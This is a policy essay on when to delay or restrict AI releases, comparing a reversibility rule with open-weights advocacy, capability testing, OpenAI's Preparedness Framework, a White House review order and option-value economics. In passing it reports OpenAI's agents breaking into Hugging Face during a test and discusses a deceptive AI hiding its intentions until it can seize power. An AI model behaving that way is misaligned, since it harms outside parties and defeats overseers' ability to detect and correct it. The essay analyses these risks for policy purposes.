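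Under the proposal, manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a security chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for all machines or none, so officials couldn't quietly exempt an army or a favoured company. The scheme would not cover laptops and other consumer devices.

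Buterin chose hardware partly because other triggers go out of date. California's proposed SB-1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards China's DeepSeek trained a strong model for about $6 million. Buterin also treats the pause as temporary, because in five years a laptop might do what takes a supercomputer today. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (2025) reports that Buterin still preferred building the pause button to the immediate slowdown Senator Sanders wanted.

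The drawbacks of the all-or-nothing design grow over time. If hospitals and power companies come to rely on AI running on industrial hardware, a 90% cut would hit them as well, and officials would hesitate to order it. The Collingridge dilemma also applies to the button, which has to be built into chips years before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Chips already in use don't have it.

### What supporters of the rule can reply

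A supporter of the reversibility rule can account for the arithmetic by judging whole programmes instead of single steps. If a company plans to put one model into 10,000 clinics, the regulator should ask whether the company could withdraw it from all of them, and how likely a permanent loss is across all the clinics. This works well when the clinics have the same model and supplier, since one careful check before the programme grows may catch a flaw they share.

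The rule works less well when a programme has no owner. Kulveit and colleagues describe thousands of firms handing over work to AI for their own reasons, without any company filing a plan to disempower anybody. An official could define "programme" broadly enough to cover the whole economy, but the rule would then delay nearly everything, which its supporters want to avoid. A company could also evade the rule by dividing a large programme into small ones.

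Expiry dates and standing reviews are meant to prevent lock-in. A permission with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it, so the system stops by default. Buterin's weekly signatures are an extreme version of this. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) recommends flexible regulation, which can adapt quickly as people learn more, as one way out of the Collingridge dilemma. Reviewers would also need indicators to measure, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest several, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision.

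An expiry date makes a system easy to end on paper, but the hospital with the discharge letters always had the right to cancel. If it has no clerks left when the permission runs out, the reviewers will renew the permission. A better condition for renewal would be a rehearsal like Huang's, in which the hospital runs for a week without the model. That would measure the hospital's dependence directly and give it a reason to keep some people who know the old job. The first review also has to come before the hospital becomes dependent, and nobody can be sure how long that takes with a new product. A short first permission, of perhaps six months, is a sensible guess.

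The third reply was Collingridge's own advice to prefer technologies that are easy to correct, meaning that people can find mistakes quickly and cheaply and repair them at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice from the same book, including keeping several options open and making a system's performance less sensitive to error. A system of many small units leaves more options open than one with a few very large units. A hospital might keep its options open by using a standard letter format that several suppliers' models can produce.

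Croy objects that flexibility is expensive and that nobody can measure its cost early on. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could work out what monitoring it would cost either. An engineer choosing between two designs therefore can't tell which is cheaper to correct, or how much extra to pay for that design. Croy also thinks that urgent work, such as the search for a cure for AIDS, may justify a less flexible design. As a compromise, he would require only some of the options under development to be easy to correct.

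The objection is weaker for AI than it was for cars. Croy himself points out that people could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a car in 1908, because they had experience of something similar. Hospitals have changed software suppliers before and have some idea what it costs to keep a second one. They know much less about how ten years of AI advice would affect doctors' judgement, so Croy's objection still holds there.

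These replies deal fairly well with a single organisation or a programme with one owner, but they do much less about competition. A firm that keeps trained staff in reserve pays for something its rivals do without, and a laboratory that reviews its use of AI every six months falls behind one that doesn't. Only an agreement or a law that binds all of them can change that. Supporters of the rule could consistently back the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, because building the tools keeps a choice open without requiring anyone to use them. They would disagree with people who want to slow AI development now, before anyone can point to a decision that can't be undone.

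## The case for a different trigger than irreversibility

Some people accept that developers can't take back published weights but don't think this should decide which releases to slow. Defenders of open weights think the benefits justify the loss of control. Others would delay any model with dangerous abilities, whether people download it or reach it through a company's servers.

### Publishing weights despite the loss of control

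Twenty-five organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, signed Nvidia's letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that other people's modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

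The signatories still oppose a ban, mostly for security reasons. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders of computer systems need similarly capable models to spot attacks and rehearse for them. If only a few companies hold the best models, each becomes a single point of failure, because criminals can break into its systems and outsiders may not notice when its model goes wrong. The signatories want governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on harms that have actually occurred.

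The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave supporters of open release an example. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself. Those models were already public, so the case shows that defenders need good open models, but not that developers must publish the newest and strongest ones immediately.

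Both sides also have money at stake. Axios points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while Anthropic, which didn't sign, sells access to closed models.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, made a more detailed case a year earlier. The commentator grants that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers a dangerous ability after its release, but points out that the developer is only one line of defence. Banks can block payments, security companies can fix weaknesses in software, and sellers of fertiliser or laboratory services can control what a weapon-maker needs. A permanent release therefore need not cause permanent harm, as long as some of the other defences hold.

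The commentator also thinks a risk estimate should count for less when nobody has much confidence in it. In the commentator's view, governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. The commentator would accept requiring leading developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release and to record why they went ahead.

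Part of this argument is out of date. In August 2025 the commentator wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. By September 2026 OpenAI had concluded that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them.

When evidence is weak, supporters of the reversibility rule would wait in some cases where the commentator would publish. They reason that if better evidence will arrive within weeks, publishing now gives up the chance to act on it.

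### Acting early only where no warning will come

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander, who says he is neutral about open weights, proposes a test that depends more on politics than on technology. He concludes that people should campaign for early restrictions only where waiting for the first small disaster, which he calls a foreshock, would be too late. He thinks the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face incident all show that the public resents the burden of preparing for a disaster, then reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has happened. Early campaigns therefore use up goodwill and often fail.

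An AI takeover meets this test. A very capable system that meant to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, so there might be no small disaster first, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years.

Hacking with open models doesn't meet this criterion. Alexander expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage, after which governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. He also expects a warning before any catastrophic bioterrorism. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups killed no one, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Someone whose anthrax letters would have killed one person would kill two, and that would be enough to make the government panic.

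Alexander's test and the reversibility rule can give opposite answers. The rule would delay publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking, but Alexander would allow the release. A simple reading of the rule allows a company to host a model that may be deceiving its developers, because the company can switch the model off. Alexander would want early action in that case, since a deceptive model might reveal itself only when the switch no longer worked.

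Alexander concedes one serious objection, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that answer. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, which would take eighteen months at two months per doubling. If AI-assisted attacks came at random, on average once every two years, there would be about a 47% chance of no attack in that time, and so no warning. With two attacks a year, the chance falls to about 5%. If each doubling took six months instead, the chance would be about 11% even with only one attack every two years. Nobody knows the real figures, but Alexander's plan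 is much safer if progress is slow or attacks are frequent.

The authorities would also have to notice that AI had helped. A company that hosts a model may have a record of the conversation, but a developer has no record when someone runs a downloaded model at home.

Even a clear warning may come too late for some models, because the ban Alexander expects would stop the next release but wouldn't remove the copies people already had. If the model used in the first attack could also help with a much worse one, criminals could go on using it for years. Alexander notes that people who download a model can't improve on it the way a leading lab could, which suggests that public models would stop getting much better after a ban. His plan therefore works best if the first disaster happens while public models are still only moderately dangerous.

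### Testing every sufficiently capable model

Three days after the open-weights letter, Dario Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website. Some people had accused the company of wanting to ban open weights to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He agrees that open models may be riskier than closed ones, because nobody can easily monitor how people use them or withdraw the weights. But he would not make openness the trigger. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing before release. The tests would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it behaves as its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Whether openness adds to the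 danger should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

Amodei also disputes the letter's claim about defence. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence takes years even in the best case. He compares this to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID vaccines. If he is right, Alexander's plan also has a problem, because the first successful attack might be a pandemic instead of a small warning.

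Amodei, however, worries most that an authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. A rule about publishing weights would miss this case, and so would a test that the government chose not to run. He would instead keep advanced chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation.

Alexander thinks the post leaves an important question unanswered. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Amodei praises only open models without dangerous abilities. If every strong open model failed the tests, mandatory testing would have much the same effect as a ban. Amodei answers partly that the result isn't known yet, and he mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which may make open models safer.

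### Opening models in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations, a research group in Brussels, addresses models that fall between safe and too dangerous. It recommends more openness for models whose developers can show more safety. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a leading model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank control who receives their data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them access to the weights.

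The group accepts that some future models may not fit any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. It would open a model only on credible evidence that the developer can control the risks, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. The commentator in AI Frontiers would put that burden on the government.

The group argues that companies need common tiers and gives an example from 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially dangerous because it might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published an updated version of its open model R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no shared test existed to check.

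A supporter of the reversibility rule would draw a line between the group's two middle options, because a developer can close a sandbox but can't undo a leak. Once a hundred approved researchers have downloaded the weights, one of them can leak the file, which would leave the developer in much the same position as if it had published the model. Checking credentials only makes a leak less likely.

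### Irremediable harm as one condition of five

OpenAI uses irreversibility differently, to help decide which dangers to prepare for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests its models and when it holds them back. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks an ability most closely if the risk meets five criteria:

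- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the ability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale above.
- **Net new:** people couldn't already do the same thing with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to repair it.

Because the last criterion contains an "or", a harm that people could repair still meets it if the harm strikes immediately. Under the framework, OpenAI currently tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

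OpenAI left persuasion out of the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, saying the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz took this to mean that the company regarded the harms of persuasion as mundane and reversible, and he doubted they would stay that way. He also objected that OpenAI had dropped "unknown unknowns" as a separate category and would instead update its list as new dangers came to light. That approach treats omissions from the list as mistakes that can be corrected later.

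The framework remained in force in 2026. In May OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still used the 2025 definition of Critical when it assessed Astra in September.

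Astra is an example of a capability trigger applied to a hosted model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the company concluded on 7 August that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. That month OpenAI reported that it had paused some training for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, and was holding back its largest planned training run. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that the large run restarted on 28 August and that smaller-scale work had continued in the meantime under stricter controls.

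OpenAI then released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first warning. By then it had strengthened the model's safeguards and restricted its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its hacking restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra could have done harm during training, before any customer used it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, when there was no public release to delay. A simple reading of the reversibility rule doesn't account for this risk, and would have let Astra go ahead on 7 August because OpenAI could switch it off.

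The safeguards also depended on OpenAI hosting the model. Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the test requests, and OpenAI relied on monitoring and account restrictions to catch misuse that the model didn't refuse. Someone with the weights could run the model without the monitoring and retrain it to refuse less. The framework accounts for this by listing the release of an existing model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment. It also suggests that testers first try retraining the model, as an attacker might.

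Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. If the rival has published its weights, the extra risk is permanent and could justify weaker safeguards on hosted models for years. A supporter of the reversibility rule would therefore be especially careful about the first open release at each new level of danger.

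In November OpenAI proposed that other laboratories adopt a shared version of this trigger. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (*AI-today.org*, 2026) says that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each level of ability before building anything stronger. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the first level would be or how a company would pass the check.

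### Up to thirty days for the government

The American government has chosen a capability trigger too, though a narrow one. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told several agencies to design a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Developers also work with the government to choose the partners, who may include operators of critical infrastructure.

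The framework is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licences. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that the administration had considered a 90-day window. It also suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses could damage its reputation and draw scrutiny on national security grounds. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn companies that depend on these models that the review could delay their access to new abilities.

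Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. OpenAI could have cut off any of those customers, and June's restriction on Anthropic's Mythos had just shown that the government could get a hosted model withdrawn. The government still slowed the release of GPT-5.6 because of what people might do with the model before anyone withdrew it.

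The order doesn't mention open weights or whether a release can be undone, so a downloadable model and a hosted one both get at most 30 days. Those days matter more for the downloadable model, because its publisher can't restrict it if officials discover a problem on day 31, as the provider of a hosted model still could. The cyber trigger also doesn't cover a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping people make a virus, even if its developer plans to publish the weights.

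### The same model under each trigger

The table applies these approaches to four models and uses the simplest form of the reversibility rule. Where a proposal doesn't cover the exact case, the entry follows from the proposal's general terms.

| Approach | A student's small open model | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | Astra as a hosted model | A model trained in secret for an army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
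| Reversibility rule | Delay | Delay | Release | No release to delay |
| Nvidia letter | Publish | Publish | Release, but keep open alternatives | Not covered |
| Alexander's test | Publish | Publish and react to the first disaster | Release, unless a takeover is a real risk | Act early only if no warning would come in time |
| Amodei's tests | Exempt | Test first | Test first | Restrict chips and distillation |
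| White House order | No review | Review only if the model is covered and Moonshot volunteers | Up to 30 days if OpenAI volunteers | No review |

The student's model is the easiest case for supporters of the rule to fix. They can add a minimum level of possible harm, below which even a permanent release goes ahead. But someone then has to judge what a model can do, which is much the same test that Amodei wants. The rule also becomes somewhat less simple, because checking whether anyone can download the weights is no longer enough to sort releases.

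The secret military model needs a different answer, because the rule can't delay a release that never happens. The rule's supporters can apply it to an earlier decision, the sale of the chips, which is hard to undo once they are abroad. Amodei would also stop those sales, but because of what the buyer could build.

Supporters of the rule can argue that it would delay Astra too, because Tang's version also tests hosted models for irreparable harm. But nobody could know whether the rule would delay Astra without first testing how well it hacks. For hosted models, the rule then depends on capability almost as much as OpenAI's framework does.

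The remaining dispute is over severe harm that people could repair. Suppose a wave of attacks cost companies $200 billion, but they restored every system within a year. This would be severe under OpenAI's framework, where the "or" means that the damage needn't be permanent. Alexander would accept the risk of billions in damage to save political effort for cases without warnings. A supporter of the rule would have to decide whether $200 billion is an acceptable cost of repair. If it isn't, "irreversible" would include "very expensive", and the rule would delay many more releases than its name suggests.

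Supporters of the rule have a stronger reply to Amodei in the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. He wants to test whether openness adds to the risk, but it is clear without testing that Moonshot can't withdraw a downloaded copy. Tests can also miss abilities that users discover later. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The same score should therefore count for less when a developer plans to publish the weights. A regulator could accept a narrow pass for a hosted model and require a wider margin for an open one, measured after testers have tried to retrain it. Under that rule, Moonshot would have needed a better result to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November than to start selling access to it in October.

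## When waiting is worth its cost

Suppose Moonshot had waited another month before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People who wanted to run the model on their own machines would have lost a month's use of it, but testers might have found a reason to keep the weights private. If nobody had tested anything in that month, or if Moonshot had meant to publish the weights regardless of the test results, the delay would have had no benefit. Economists worked out the general form of this tradeoff in the 1970s, using examples about land.

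### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. If the owner builds now and the land turns out to be precious, nobody can restore it. If the owner waits and the land turns out to be ordinary, the owner can still build and has lost only the income from the years in between. Leaving the land alone is therefore worth more than it seems to someone who treats the decision as now or never.

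Arrow and Fisher called the difference quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Sunstein describes the same idea as lost flexibility.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by studying plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average will make irreversible decisions too often. The case for waiting holds even for a planner who doesn't mind taking risks.

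*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) sets out three conditions for the argument. The future benefits must be uncertain, the investment must be irreversible, and the decision-maker must have some chance of learning more. An owner who will never learn more about the land may as well decide today.

Waiting isn't always worthwhile, even when all three conditions hold. In Bernanke's model (1980, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*), a firm goes ahead with a project only when deferring it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Bernanke used this to explain slumps. After an event with unclear long-run effects, waiting becomes more valuable to many firms at once, so they all postpone their investments. An alarming AI incident could give regulators the same reason to wait, but only until someone explains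 it.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turns the economists' result into advice for governments, the "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle". When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. Delaying an AI release can preserve such an option, but people lose the release's benefits during the delay, and that loss can outweigh the option's value.

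Sunstein's separate principle for catastrophes is to take special precautions against the worst case, because people underestimate how much a catastrophic loss should count and because sometimes nobody can estimate its probability. His principle for irreversible harm applies mainly to published weights, while the catastrophe principle also covers a hosted model that could help someone make a pandemic virus.

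### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and doesn't know whether it is harmful. There is an 80% chance that it is harmless and a 20% chance that it is harmful. Releasing a harmless model brings a gain of 30, and releasing a harmful one causes a loss of L, in, say, millions of dollars. L is the total loss, or only the loss before withdrawal if the developer can withdraw the model. Waiting costs 5 and reveals for certain whether the model is harmful.

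On average, releasing now is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × L, which is 24 − 0.2L. A developer who waits will release only a harmless model, so waiting is worth 24 − 5 = 19, however large L is. Waiting is therefore better when 0.2L is greater than 5, which means L is greater than 25. If p is the probability of harm and d is the cost of the delay, the general condition is pL > d. The gain of 30 drops out because the developer collects it from a harmless model either way, just later if they wait.

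With L = 100, releasing now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 19. A developer who looks only at the average sees a gain of 4 and releases the model, which is the mistake Henry described. With L = 10, releasing now is worth 22, so the developer should release the model and accept that it may do some harm.

Because real tests miss some harmful models, waiting is worthwhile only if qpL > d, where q is the share of harmful models that the tests detect. With L = 100 and q = 0.2, the delay prevents an average loss of 4 but causes a loss of 5, so it isn't worthwhile. The table gives the average result when the developer publishes every model in which the testers find nothing wrong.

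| Loss if harmful (L) | Release now | Wait, test finds every harmful model | Wait, test finds one harmful model in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 19 | 17.4 |
| 25 | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| 100 | 4 | 19 | 3 |
| 300 | −36 | 19 | −29 |

In the last row, the weak test looks better than no test, but both are worse than never releasing the model, which is worth 0. The condition qpL > d applies only when releasing now is better than never releasing. Above L = 120, releasing now is worse, so the test has to be good enough to make releasing after it better than never releasing. At L = 300, it would have to detect more than about two-thirds of harmful models.

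Testers can also raise false alarms. If they wrongly stop one harmless model in ten, the developer loses another 2.4 on average. Even with a test that finds every harmful model, waiting is then worthwhile only if L exceeds 37.

Reversibility matters in this example only because it affects L. Suppose a harmful model does damage of 10 a week. If the developer can notice the damage and withdraw the model within a week, L is 10 and the release should go ahead. If that takes ten weeks, L is 100 and the developer should wait. The break-even point is two and a half weeks. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the damage continues until people find some other defence, which usually makes L much larger. But L can be small for an irreversible release, such as a student's small open model, and large for a reversible one, such as a hosted model that disables a hospital in an afternoon.

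A regulator doesn't need to know p exactly. With L = 100 and d = 5, a perfect test is worth waiting for at any probability of harm from just above 5% to about 83%. Above that, the model is too likely to fail for even a perfect test to be worth waiting for. Two officials who put the risk at 10% and 40% could therefore both want the test.

Waiting is always a net loss if nobody learns anything from it, because the delay does some harm and brings no benefit. So the White House's 30 days are worthwhile only if the agencies use them to test the model and the developer is willing to change its plans based on the results.

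### How long, and how much

The example treats waiting as a single step, but a developer could test for one week or for twenty. Suppose each week of testing finds a fifth of the harmful models that earlier tests missed, and each week of delay causes a loss of 1. With L = 100, the first week prevents an average loss of 4. The second prevents 3.2, and each later week prevents less, because fewer harmful models remain undetected. The seventh week still prevents slightly more loss than it causes, but the eighth prevents only 0.84, so the developer should stop after seven. With L = 10, even the first week prevents only 0.4, so the developer should release the model immediately.

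A delay should end when people would no longer learn enough from another week to justify it, rather than after a fixed period. That could be three days for one model and six months for another. Companies would argue, though, about how much the testers were learning.

The older results need a qualification when the decision is how much to do rather than whether to do it. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved them for all-or-nothing choices, or for benefits that rise linearly with the amount invested. Publishing a model's weights is close to all-or-nothing, but deploying agents isn't, since a company can start with a hundred or a million.

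In 1980 Larry Epstein showed that in such cases the prospect of learning can justify a larger first commitment. Narain and colleagues discuss his example of a firm that buys machines before it knows its product's price and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily do the machines' job, the firm should buy fewer machines and wait to learn the price. If they can't, it should buy more, because without machines it couldn't take advantage of a high price.

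If a hospital network will find out next year whether a diagnostic agent is safe, but couldn't train its staff quickly then, it may make sense to train more of them now.

Narain and colleagues think economists have made too much of such exceptions. They show that several conditions others had treated as necessary for the result are only sufficient, so waiting may still be worthwhile in cases that don't meet them. They regard the real exceptions as special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* describes one, in which people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later. Epstein's result is therefore a minor problem for the reversibility rule in decisions about whether to publish weights, but a reason for some care in decisions about how many agents to deploy.

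### Learning that comes only from use

Harms that appear only in use, as in the psychosis case, are a more serious problem for any delay. In the worked example, q would be close to zero for such harms, so waiting would prevent almost none of them and still lose 5 for every model.

A developer can learn more from a small release than from a long wait. Suppose the developer in the example, still facing L = 100, first offers the model to a tenth of its users. A harmful model does damage of 10 in this trial, and the trial detects four out of five harmful models. Like the delay, the trial forgoes 5 in benefits. The developer then releases every model that passes, and any undetected harmful model does a further 100 in damage. The trial is worth 13 on average, compared with 4 for releasing the model to everybody at once and 3 for waiting for the weak laboratory test.

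*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses a similar middle course for a firm deciding whether to adopt AI. The firm can install a system now, wait a year, or run a pilot and decide later. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, counts only the adopting firm's profits, so the model leaves out harm to anyone else. It is still useful for working out when a pilot is better than the other two options.

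Suppose today's AI would earn a firm 10 a year and cost 15 to install. Next year's models will earn either 10 or 30, with equal chances, but a system installed today would gain only a tenth of any improvement. If the firm waits and installs next year only if the better models arrive, it makes 7.5 on average over the two years. If it installs now, and a year of running the system makes it a fifth better at using AI, it makes 8.2. If it waits but runs a pilot that costs 1 and learns as much from it, it makes 9.5.

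The pilot is the best choice because it costs little and the firm learns from it. If it cost 3, it would be worth no more than waiting, and above that waiting would be better. In Tewari's model, a pilot beats waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, however uncertain the future is. If the firm learned much more from running the full system than from the pilot, so that its returns rose by half, installing immediately would be worth 11.5 and would be the best choice.

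People who prefer to deploy first and correct problems later can cite that last result, because some lessons come only from ordinary use by many people, and a pilot with ten volunteers won't provide them. But the firm in Tewari's model bears the damage from its own mistakes. A developer whose users bear part of the damage has a reason to argue for learning through full deployment even when a pilot would be enough.

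The developer also has to be able to end a pilot. So a company that intends to publish a model's weights would first offer the model as a hosted service. The trial would show how ordinary customers use the model, but not what people do with it once they can remove its safeguards. Testers can get some idea of this by retraining the model, but a few testers working for a month may miss something that thousands of people would find within a year.

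### When waiting also causes a permanent loss

The people in Arrow and Fisher's example lose only some income by waiting. Sunstein warns that in other cases every option carries irreversible harms, and that regulation itself can cause them.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes one kind of irreversibility that favors acting early and another that favors waiting. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone is sure how much damage they do. But a power company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to find out more before requiring the equipment. Pindyck reports that Charles Kolstad put both into one model in 1992. If people can recover the full cost of cutting pollution, then the faster they expect to learn, the less they should pollute now.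 If they can't recover some of the cost, uncertainty could justify polluting either more or less.

In Pindyck's model, a government can pay an unrecoverable cost to permanently end a kind of pollution whose damage changes unpredictably. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it should act once the expected damage equals the cost. Because the damage is uncertain, it should instead wait until the expected damage is γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a 4% discount rate, no expected trend, and damage that typically moves by 20% in a year, γ is 2, so the expected damage must be twice the cost. If the damage typically moves by 40% in a year, the expected damage must be almost four times the cost.

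The calculation suggests different standards of evidence for different AI rules. Buterin's plan to put a security chip in every industrial AI machine would cost manufacturers money they couldn't recover, so a government should want strong evidence before adopting it. Holding back one release for 30 days commits a government to much less, because it can drop the practice for the next model if the delay proves pointless.

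Delay can also cause a permanent loss to people outside the company. Suppose that in the worked example there is a 5% chance that, during the delay, criminals carry out an attack that defenders could have stopped with the new model, causing a loss of 200. This adds 10 to the expected loss from waiting, bringing it to 15, so L must exceed 75 for the delay to be worthwhile. With L = 100 the developer should still wait, but with L = 50 it should release the model. The calculation depends only on how large and likely each loss is, whether or not the loss is permanent.

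The same reasoning applies to human extinction. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, accepts that delaying AI far more capable than people would give researchers longer to make it safe. But such an AI might also protect people from engineered diseases and other dangerous technologies, so a delay would leave them exposed for longer. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined, and to increase it if AI is less dangerous.

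In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case that delay leads to deaths. He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. A superintelligence, meaning an AI well beyond human ability, might cure most of these conditions, and nobody could bring back those who died waiting for it. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

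He first compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to about 33% if people gained only 20 years.

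Bostrom then lets people wait while the technology becomes safer. If p₀ is the risk at the start, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay in years is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these delays:

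| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless when safety work achieves almost nothing, as in the worked example when q is close to zero. When the work goes very fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense when its pace is between these extremes.

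In a more realistic version, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest in the weeks and months after the system exists, when they can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which helps only if those in charge act on the results. This fits the reversibility rule, which favors a check just before a large step. It gives less support for slowing AI research years in advance.

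Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and doesn't present the calculation as a policy recommendation. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one. Developers might carry on in less careful countries. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. A short pause might also become permanent if officials keep deciding that it is too soon to end it. A revocable decision would then have deprived people of everything the technology could have done for them.

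Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that this is a serious omission, especially since Bostrom's earlier work emphasised future generations. Most people would also reject a large risk of everyone dying in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000, and Bostrom never asks whether the world's population should consent to the gamble.

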